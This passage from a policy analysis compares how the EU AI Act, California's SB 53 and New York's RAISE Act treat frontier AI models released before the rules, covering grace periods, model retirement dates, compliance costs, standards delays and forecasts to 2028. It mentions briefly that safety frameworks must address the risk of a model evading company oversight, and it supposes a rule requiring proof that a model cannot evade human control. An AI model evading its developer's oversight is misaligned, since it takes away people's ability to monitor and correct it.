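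Unlike the grace period, this relief has no end date, so some old models will never fully meet the rules for new ones. The relief is well justified on Shavell's reasoning, because retraining a large model is very expensive and may add little if the model will soon be retired. It also can't encourage developers to lose records in future, since it covers only models released before August 2025. But a developer could exaggerate how hard its records are to find, and outsiders would have trouble checking. The relief does not extend to the duties on large-scale risks, which a developer can meet by testing the model as it is now.

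### How do California and New York treat existing models?

California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes any later training by the developer. Neither law exempts models from before it took effect, but whether a duty covers an existing model depends on what triggers that duty.

| Duty | What it attaches to | Does it cover a model released before the law took effect? |
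|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (large developers) | The developer and all its frontier models | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report | The release of a new or substantially modified model | Only once the developer releases a substantially modified version |
| Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | The model for as long as it exists | Yes |
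| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months (large developers) | Continued use inside the company | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement (large developers, New York only) | Developing, releasing or operating a model | Yes |

Large developers are those with revenue above $500 million a year. The laws are similar because New York copied much of California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original RAISE Act did not require a transparency report and that the 2026 amendment added this requirement.

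The disclosure statement is New York's main addition for models already in use. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the state learns who runs an old model but not whether the model is safe.

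Neither definition section defines "substantially modified." Instead, a large developer sets its own threshold, because its safety framework must describe how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. It must publish the framework, follow it, and justify any important change within 30 days, so the public could at least see an unreasonably high threshold. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter transparency report but don't have to publish a framework.

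A badly designed trigger could miss large changes. Suppose a framework requires a new report only if a model scores at least 10 percent higher on some test than the previous version. Ten updates of 9 percent each would more than double the score without requiring a report. If the framework instead compared each version with the last one that had a report, the second update would require a new report. New York's regulator has the power to write detailed rules and could use it to specify what triggers a new report.

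New York also dropped a rule that covered some new models made from old ones. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost was more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not mention distilled models. A distilled model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train is therefore probably outside both states' laws, even if it is nearly as capable as the larger model. The EU's guidelines also do not count the larger model's training toward the total, but the EU's thresholds are much lower.

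### One model under three laws

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it in July 2025. In March 2026 the developer uses another 6 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model and releases the new version. In September 2026 a customer fine-tunes its own copy of that version.

| Event | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025: first release | Old model, with until August 2027 to comply | Too small to be a frontier model | Too small to be a frontier model |
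| March 2026: the developer's update | Still the same old model | Now a frontier model at 1.2 × 10²⁶, so a transparency report is due | No duties until January 2027, when those on existing models begin |
| September 2026: the customer fine-tunes with 10²³ operations | The customer does not become a provider | The customer is not a frontier developer | The same |
| Or the customer uses 5 × 10²⁵ | The customer is the provider of a new model and must comply immediately | The customer is probably not a frontier developer | The same |

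The model still counts as old in the EU after the March update, but the update makes it a frontier model in California. The customer's larger fine-tuning run uses less computing power than the developer's update, but only the customer's run creates a new model under EU law.

The last row is uncertain for the two states. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The customer has used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations itself, but someone could argue that the original training counts too. The position of ordinary customers is clearer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

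The EU result could also change if the customer had fine-tuned the model through the developer's online service. The Commission treats control of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as an important sign of who modified it. If the developer kept control of the weights, the Commission might treat the customer's version as part of the old model.

### Models that nobody can recall

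A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw it for every user at once. An old model is therefore often easier to bring up to a new standard than an old hospital is. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't change or delete their copies.

Under EU law, a developer that uploads a model for download has put it on the market, just like one that sells access online. The Commission can ask for a recall, which could remove a downloadable model's official download page but would not reach existing copies. Someone who keeps running an unchanged copy does not become the model's provider, although a company that builds the model into a product may have separate duties for that product.

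The August 2027 deadline will achieve less for downloadable models. A developer can still publish a data summary for a model that people downloaded in 2024, but it can't add a safeguard to their copies. Requiring a risk assessment is most useful before release, but the deadline falls after these models were released.

Open-source developers also have fewer duties. If a model is free to use, change and share, its developer can skip much of the documentation but still needs a copyright policy and a data summary. This exemption doesn't cover the most advanced models. The Commission allows it partly because anyone can inspect an open-source model.

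The Digital Omnibus allows for the difficulty of recalling a released system in its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If users get around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures, but only ones that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. Demanding a recall that nobody can carry out would be pointless, but this limit means that a developer may have to do less about misuse after giving up control of its system.

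If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution terms and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, the EU holds that company responsible as the model's provider. The two states' laws rely on the original developer instead. California, for example, gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the developer may never hear about an incident that involves a downloaded copy.

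### Models that never leave the company

A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. EU law mainly regulates models on the market, but in its guidelines the Commission interprets this to include unreleased models if the company uses them for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens a company's job applicants would probably qualify, but one that helps researchers plan experiments might not.

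The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company builds into its own system for purely internal purposes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not extend to the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. Even for those models, the rules apply only if there is a link to the EU, so it is doubtful that they cover a model that an American company uses only in its California offices.

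The Commission's interpretation brings more models under the Act, but it could also delay the rules for some of them by making them count as old. Suppose a company began using a model to answer European customers' emails in June 2025 and released it publicly that October. If the internal use counts as putting the model on the market, the model was on the market before the cut-off date, and the company could claim the grace period.

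California and New York deal with internal use more directly. A company that uses a model only internally has not "deployed" it, so it does not have to issue a transparency report, however capable the model is. But a large developer's safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. Both states exempt these assessments from their public-records laws, so the public may not learn what they contain.

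## What do the older cases predict for safety rules on frontier AI?

Deadlines for AI rules are likely to be postponed where companies can't easily comply until someone else finishes a technical standard. The older cases are a poorer guide to how long developers will keep old models in use, because a model becomes uneconomic much sooner than a power plant.

| Older pattern | What it requires | Do frontier models fit? | Likely strength | Confidence |
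|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners keep exempt equipment longer | Old equipment costs little more to run than a new, compliant replacement | Rarely, if the developer hosts the model | Weak | Fairly high |
| Firms rush to beat a cut-off date | Products can reach the market in months, and the exemption is worth having | Partly | Weak for models, stronger for high-risk systems | Low |
| Owners keep changes below the trigger | The owner influences what counts as a large change | Yes | Moderate | Low |
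| Firms hold back research to get a rule relaxed | Regulators learn what is feasible from the firms | Mostly not, under current laws | Weak | Moderate |
| Deadlines slip when outside work is late | Complying without that work is hard | No, but high-risk systems do | Strong for high-risk systems | High |
| Firms comply early | Compliance is cheap, or investors and customers can see it | Yes, for large developers | Moderate | Moderate |
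| Established firms back rules that burden entrants | The rule makes entry costly | Mostly not, because small developers have fewer duties | Weak | Low |

### How long does a model stay in service?

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. Developers usually retire these models within two and a half years. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI and Google Cloud, and counts from the release date or the date in the model's name:

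| Model | Start | Retired or due to retire | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (first version still listed) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
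| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |

Between July 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic retired 11 Claude models with a date in their names. They had lasted between 12 and 25 months, with a median of 14. Anthropic has now retired every model on its list from before August 2025, so lifespan figures for that group are not too low from leaving out models that are still running.

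Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. An old model takes up chips that its successor could use, whereas an old power plant has its own site and boilers, which a new plant elsewhere doesn't need. Google has closed some models to new customers before their retirement date. When a developer complained about this in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, the reply was that limiting access would keep the service reliable.

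Because models are withdrawn so soon, the EU's two-year grace period for old general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, will work like a permanent exemption for most of the models listed. Anthropic's own platforms offered eight of the listed Claude models when the period began, five of those after six months, and none after twelve. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 have lasted longer, but OpenAI will remove them from its standard service by 14 January 2027, more than six months before the grace period ends.

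There are exceptions. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers. If Anthropic still offers the model in the EU in August 2027, the deadline will apply to it.

### How much would compliance have to cost?

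New source bias depends on the cost gap between old and new equipment. That gap grows much faster with AI than with the ageing machine in the earlier example.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's research on the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score. They found that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. If a year-old model costs 13 units per task, an equally good new one costs 1. An exemption makes the old model cheaper only if

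*compliance cost per task > cost of the old model − cost of the new model = 13 − 1 = 12 units.*

Compliance would have to make the new model 13 times as expensive. Other estimates of the yearly fall give different thresholds:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Compliance must add more than |
|---|---|---|
| One maths test, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) | 3.23-fold | 2.23 units |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after AI first reaches a score | 4.7-fold | 3.7 units |
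| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 12 units |
| Roodman and Bye, when AI first reaches a score | 75-fold | 74 units |

Even at the lowest estimate, compliance would have to more than triple the cost of the new model. Documentation and risk assessment cost roughly the same however many people use the model, so they add very little to the cost of each task if the model is popular.

The calculation has some weaknesses. A developer deciding which model to run cares about its own costs, but Roodman and Bye measured prices. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, in which case part of the early fall in prices would reflect lower profit rather than lower costs. Two models with the same score may also suit different customers. But these problems would have to be very large to reverse the result.

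Rules can also delay new models. If a regulator held back each new model for three months, developers would probably run the old ones for about three months longer. The EU, California and New York don't require approval before release, so this effect should be small unless they start requiring it.

### Where could old models survive?

A fixed compliance cost matters more when a model has few users. Suppose a new model costs 1 cent per task to run, plus $10 million a year for compliance, while an exempt old model costs 13 cents per task. With a billion tasks a year, compliance adds 1 cent to each, so the new model is still much cheaper, at 2 cents against 13. With 50 million tasks it adds 20 cents, so the old model is cheaper, at 13 cents against 21. The two cost the same at about 83 million tasks. A specialist developer could be below that level, though it might be exempt from the most expensive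 duties because of its size.

New source bias is more likely with high-risk systems, because most of their exemptions have no end date and replacing a system can mean retraining staff and testing everything that connects to it.

However, many such systems depend on a hosted model that its provider will eventually shut down. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions along with the model they are based on. If a company screens job applicants with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, it needs another model by January 2027. After the high-risk rules begin in December 2027, a forced switch like this might count as a significant change and end the exemption. A company that runs its own copy of a downloadable model can keep it unchanged indefinitely. The exemption may therefore encourage companies to build high-risk systems on downloaded models and then avoid improving them.

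Downloaded models can also stay in use without any exemption, but most users will have good reasons to switch to newer ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a home computer trailed the most advanced models by a year or less, so a better free model usually appears soon. Some people may keep an old model because it has weaker safeguards.

Some customers keep using a hosted model for reasons unrelated to its running cost. VentureBeat describes users campaigning passionately to preserve GPT-4o, and one critic who thought their attachment was evidence that the model was unsafe. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer needed its data processed in Canada, but the newer Gemini models seemed to be available only elsewhere. If developers delayed new models in a region because of its rules, customers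 there could be stuck on older models in the same way.

### Do developers rush releases or disguise updates?

A developer can release a finished AI model quickly before a rule takes effect, much as buyers rushed to get trucks before 2007. But the model's exemption is worth less, because the developer will replace the model soon and the successor has to comply on release. Rushing out one model therefore mainly postpones the work of setting up a compliance process.

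Release dates around the EU's cut-off of 2 August 2025 show no clear rush to beat it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 22 July and the video model Veo 3.0 a week later. But Claude Opus 4.1 came out on 5 August, GPT-5 on 7 August and Google's image model Imagen 4 on 14 August. Developers that badly wanted the grace period would probably have released those models a few days or weeks earlier. Anthropic's list also has no model from December 2025, the last month before California began requiring a transparency report for new releases.

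Large developers now release models so often that one will come out just before almost any cut-off, so these few dates are not a proper test.

Companies have a stronger reason to rush high-risk systems to market before December 2027, because the exemption for these systems can last indefinitely and covers later copies. Such a rush would be hard to detect, since many of these systems are business software with no public sales figures.

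Developers may also have a reason to describe a large update as a small one, much as power companies argued for a broad definition of routine maintenance. California and New York make this possible by letting a large developer define "substantially modified" in its own safety framework. But developers currently gain little from it, because a large change only triggers a transparency report, which a large developer already has the staff to write. The temptation would be much greater if a large change triggered an outside audit or a delay.

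A version number is poor evidence that a developer is avoiding these laws. Anthropic called its models Claude 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.1 before any of the laws applied, so names such as Claude Fable 5.2 don't suggest that it is avoiding them. A better test would be to check whether the developer published a new report for each update that greatly improved a model's dangerous capabilities. Repeated failures to do so would be good evidence of avoidance.

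### Would developers hold back safety work?

Holding back research, as Chrysler may have done, can help a company only if the rule demands a result that nobody has yet achieved.

Current laws on frontier models mostly require developers to follow procedures, such as assessing risks, publishing documents and reporting incidents. A developer can't plausibly argue that publishing a safety framework is technically impossible, particularly when its rivals have already done so. Safety research also has commercial value, because customers don't want a model that leaks their data. By contrast, few car buyers in 1975 would have paid extra for a catalytic converter.

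Companies in Europe and Colorado have openly asked for later AI deadlines, but their requests don't show that any company did less work because it expected a delay. Some may sensibly have waited for the standards, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference.

The risk would increase if a law set a technology-forcing standard for frontier models, for example by requiring developers to prove that a model can't evade human control. Only a few companies could show whether that was feasible, and each would know that its success might make the rule permanent. A regulator would need its own researchers and testing facilities, as the EPA needed evidence from catalyst makers.

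### Which deadlines depend on unfinished standards?

The rules for high-risk systems closely resemble the older cases in which outside work was late. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the standards bodies missed both their original deadline and an extended one, which it dates to August 2025. A timeline from the Council of the EU puts the extended deadline in August 2026. By October 2026 only one of the standards had gained legal effect, and the rest were still in development.

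That standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its compliance work. The standards still in development include one on risk management and part of a framework for trustworthiness, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. These are closer to the technical questions that companies most want answered.

CEN and CENELEC (2025), the standards bodies concerned, sped up the process by deciding to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. They called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". Comments from the consultation will be addressed only in the next version, so a company may build its process around a standard that soon changes. American agencies took a similar risk when they met deadlines by issuing rules before the public had commented.

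Once a standard is finished, the European Commission must still check that it reflects the law. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the quality-management standard as adopted on 12 July 2026 and legally effective on 14 October, about three months later. At that pace, the standards bodies would have to adopt the other standards by about the end of February 2027 to give companies the six months' notice that the Commission first proposed.

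The rules for frontier models depend much less on this process. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to the code of practice instead. Following the code doesn't give developers the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would, but their duties have begun and the Commission is enforcing them. A future law requiring independent audits of frontier models could create the problem that now affects high-risk systems, because there might be too few qualified auditors.

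### Would large developers welcome the rules?

Some firms comply before they have to, as large banks did when investors compared their capital ratios. Most large frontier developers also published safety policies before California required them to. Customers and journalists can compare these policies, but no single number measures them the way a capital ratio measures a bank, so a company can get credit for publishing a policy that commits it to very little. Early compliance is therefore most likely where a duty is cheap to meet and outsiders can easily see whether a company has met it.

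Established firms may also support rules because the rules burden their competitors more. A compliance cost of $10 million matters much less to a developer with billions in revenue than to a start-up. But California and New York put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, which reduces this advantage and may reverse it. The EU's grace period gives established developers a clearer benefit, because it still applies when they train their own models further but not when another company heavily modifies them.

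Support for a law is weak evidence of motive, because a developer may want to keep out competitors, may want to reduce real risks, or may already comply. It would be stronger evidence if a developer supported strict duties for new models while asking for an exemption for its own existing ones.

### Which remedies carry over?

Attaching duties to continued deployment instead of release works well for hosted models. The developer can comply or withdraw the model, much as tanker owners had to fit a double hull or stop carrying oil. Withdrawing a model is also much cheaper than taking a tanker out of the oil trade, because the developer usually has a replacement ready. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring most of its models and Anthropic at least 60 days, though OpenAI may give less for safety or compliance reasons.

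A grace period of six to twelve months would therefore usually give customers time to switch. Two years is too long if lawmakers want the rule to affect the models in use when it was adopted. But Shavell's reasoning supports leniency towards a model with only four months left in service, since full documentation would cost almost as much as for a new model and do much less good. Lawmakers could require incident reports and risk tests immediately, and full documentation only if the model stays in service for more than a year.

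Retiring models faster also has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that users lose models they value and researchers lose the chance to compare them with newer ones. The company hopes to make past models public again eventually, which would be harder if each one had to meet every new rule. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting lighter requirements for limited research access.

For downloadable models, the important duties have to apply before release. A long grace period is especially harmful for these models because one released during it can stay in use permanently.

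If the EU postpones the high-risk rules again, it could copy the American railway law and give extra time only to companies that have made progress. Quality management would be a reasonable first milestone, because a standard for it already exists. Companies that had prepared would then keep more of their advantage over those that had not.

Late fees are harder to apply to frontier AI. The EPA could charge Navistar for each fraction of a gram an engine emitted over the limit, but there is no agreed unit for how far a model falls short of a safety rule. A fee based on revenue from the late model would be simple, but a developer would pay the same for a missing document as for a serious unassessed risk.

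### What should happen by August 2028?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often compliance deadlines move, so the probabilities below are judgements based on the older cases and the current state of the AI rules.

| Date | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | The EU's deadline for old general-purpose models takes effect on time | 90% |
| 2 August 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and all Claude models from before August 2025 are absent from their developers' standard services for programmers | 90% |
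| 2 December 2027 | At least one of the planned standards for high-risk systems still has no legal effect | 80% |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start on time | 60% |
| 2 December 2027 | The Commission has not fined any developer over an old general-purpose model | 95% |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk systems in products start on time | 55% |
| 2 August 2028 | Anthropic has retired at least three quarters of the models it released in 2026 | 80% |

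The August 2027 deadline should hold because it doesn't depend on new standards and few large developers will still have much to lose from it. A quick fine is unlikely. The Commission's staff is small, and in the older case of power plants, the EPA took two decades to seriously enforce the trigger for old plants.

The December 2027 deadline is much less certain. The date is fixed, and moving it would require another law. But the standards may well be late again, and they weren't the only argument for the last delay. Raposo notes that the language around it also included "simplification", "burden reduction" and competitiveness. Many of the older deadlines that were postponed once were postponed again, though these are well-known cases and probably exaggerate the risk.

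Another delay should come with some warning. The last one took about eight months from proposal to law, so a similar one would need a proposal by about April 2027. If none has appeared by that summer, the probability that the rules start on time should rise well above 60 percent.

The August 2028 estimate depends partly on what happens in December. If the first set of rules starts on time, the second probably will too, with a probability of perhaps 85 percent. If the first set moves, that falls to perhaps 10 percent, because legislators would probably move both together, as they did in 2026. The overall probability is then

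*0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.55.*

The last prediction tests the claim that new source bias is weak for hosted models. By August 2028, the models that Anthropic released in 2026 will be about 20 to 31 months old, and Anthropic had retired most of its earlier models by that age. If many of the 2026 models are still in service, rules on new models may have made old ones more attractive. Slower falls in cost or a larger supply of chips could also keep old models in service, so one would also need to check whether the models that lasted longest were those with the lightest legal duties.
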